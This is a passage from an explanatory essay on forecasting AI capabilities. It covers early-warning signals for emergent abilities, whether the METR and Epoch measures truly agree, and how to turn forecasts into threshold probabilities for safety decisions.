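Floors also make emergence hard to forecast, but forecasters can use evidence besides scores near chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) trained small models further on examples of the task they wanted to forecast. The ability then appeared in models that were otherwise too weak, and more examples lowered the threshold at which it appeared. They varied the number of examples, fitted a curve to the threshold, and extrapolated it to models with no such training.

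*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* tested its method on four benchmarks where the answer was already known, including MMLU and GSM8K. In only some cases, the method correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would do better than chance. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues support the basic mechanism, since training on the test task also lowered the scale at which their models beat chance on MMLU. But a fourfold increase in compute is small, and the method requires training examples, which may not exist for a task that no model can do yet.

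*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tries to predict when a model will learn induction during a single training run. Induction means continuing a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. Before a model can do this, one of its attention heads normally learns to look at the previous token. Howe monitored that head and raised an alarm when its score passed a fixed threshold.

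The main experiment used 30 tiny two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and its timing ranked the runs almost perfectly by when they learned induction (rank correlation 0.977). Training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it did little more than detect the change as it happened. Howe used half the runs to set a 300-step interval, which contained the correct time for all 15 of the others. Ignoring the alarm and guessing the middle of the range for every run could have missed by almost 900 steps.

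Howe then publicly committed to the rule and applied it to new runs. It was right for 10 of 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. Across all 20 runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the rule's success rate is 76% to 99%.

Unusually, the study also tested for false alarms. Howe trained models that could not learn induction, and the alarm did not go off in any of the ten whose training text contained no repetition. It did go off in all ten models trained on another artificial language, where looking at the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. Requiring an early sign of copying as well removed these false alarms. Zero false alarms in ten runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

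The 975-step delay also depended on the training setup, and halving the learning rate or the batch size made it about 2.3 times longer. A proportional rule did better than a fixed delay. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the point where the ability appeared. If that held for a large model whose ability would appear on day 60 of training, developers would get about nine days of warning.

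There is little reason yet to expect the method to hold up. It needs an ability with a known internal precursor, and researchers know of none for skills like planning a cyberattack. Published checkpoints can't settle the question either. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, induction appeared at the same point in training at every size, so there was no timing difference to predict. The method also gives warning only after an expensive run has begun, so it could help developers decide when to pause and test a model but can't help a government plan several years ahead.

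### When two measures agree

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its capability scores predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Growth in both measures appears to have sped up in 2024. Capability growth roughly doubled that spring, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, and METR's researchers found that the doubling time for time horizons may have fallen from seven months to four.

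These two measures have too much in common for their agreement to be strong evidence. They cover many of the same models, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be highly correlated. They also lean towards similar skills. Epoch AI points out that the three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind reasoning models. If progress sped up only in these subjects, both measures would still accelerate.

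The statistics could also produce a false acceleration. Each measure joins easy tests, which older models can partly do, to harder ones that distinguish newer models. Both measures use S-shaped curves to put the results on one scale. If the harder tests separate models more sharply and the curves don't fully correct for this, steady progress will appear to speed up where the tests join. The index gives each benchmark its own slope, which should help, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same basic curve. New benchmarks also tend to test what new models are good at. Reasoning models and tests that reward reasoning arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

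Epoch AI's fourth measure, built from the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Because WeirdML is a single test, this result would be expected if the speed-up came from joining tests together. But WeirdML also gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

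Joining different tests together is unlikely to explain all of the apparent acceleration, since extended reasoning more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on a single mathematics test. The agreement between the two measures is decent evidence that progress in mathematics and software sped up, but much weaker evidence about abilities in general. Averaging the measures is unlikely to add much precision. If they were equally precise and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would reduce the standard error by 5%, compared with 29% if the errors were independent. A better check would be to run one unchanged set of older tests, including some outside mathematics and programming, on both old and new models.

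### Probabilities for decisions

Someone deciding whether to release a model, or when to require safeguards, usually needs the probability that the model will cross a dangerous threshold rather than the average slope. Suppose the benchmark in the six-family example measures help with cyberattacks, and a developer considers 80% accuracy dangerous. The prediction distribution, a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, gives a 13% chance that the new model will exceed 80%. A reader who saw only the central forecast of 69%, or only the random-effects interval for the mean, which stops at 78%, might conclude that the model will be safe.

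Whether 13% is too high depends on the costs. Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit and would completely prevent the harm from a dangerous release, which would otherwise cost 20. The developer should then add them whenever the probability is above 5%. A better forecast can raise the probability. If careful tuning does make slopes steeper, the forecast for a carefully tuned family has a narrower interval but a 21% chance of exceeding 80%.

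Tail probabilities are the least certain part of a forecast, because they depend on assumptions that can't be tested with only a few families. For a threshold of 90%, the t distribution gives a probability of 1.8%, while a normal distribution with the same centre and scale gives 0.1%. A forecaster should report both and add some probability for a change in the population, such as another advance like reasoning models. There is no formula for how much to add, and the index has had only one clear break in under four years, which is too little data to estimate a rate.

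A full probability distribution is still more useful than a single date or score. In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders at one point gave a 17% chance of a score below 165, a 50% chance of 165 to 175, and a 33% chance of 175 or more. Anyone can grade such a forecast once the result is known, and a record of many graded forecasts would show whether events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

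General capability is also the wrong quantity for many decisions. Models with the same index score can differ widely on a particular skill, so a forecast for one skill needs a wider interval to cover that variation. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for particular domains, including one for cybersecurity that uses tests outside the general index. Performance on practical work can also differ from what an index score suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the index. For safety decisions, the best result anyone can get from a model usually matters more than its result on a standard setup, because an attacker can adapt the tools.

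Public indices cover mainly released models, so they may omit the models that matter most. In *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, Lifland (2026) cites Anthropic figures that put an internal model at 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. He compares this gap to the one between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's scale is separate from Epoch AI's, so these scores can't be added directly to Epoch's trend. A regulator who relies on public scores could therefore be forecasting an ability that a company already has, and would need developers to report their internal results to find out.
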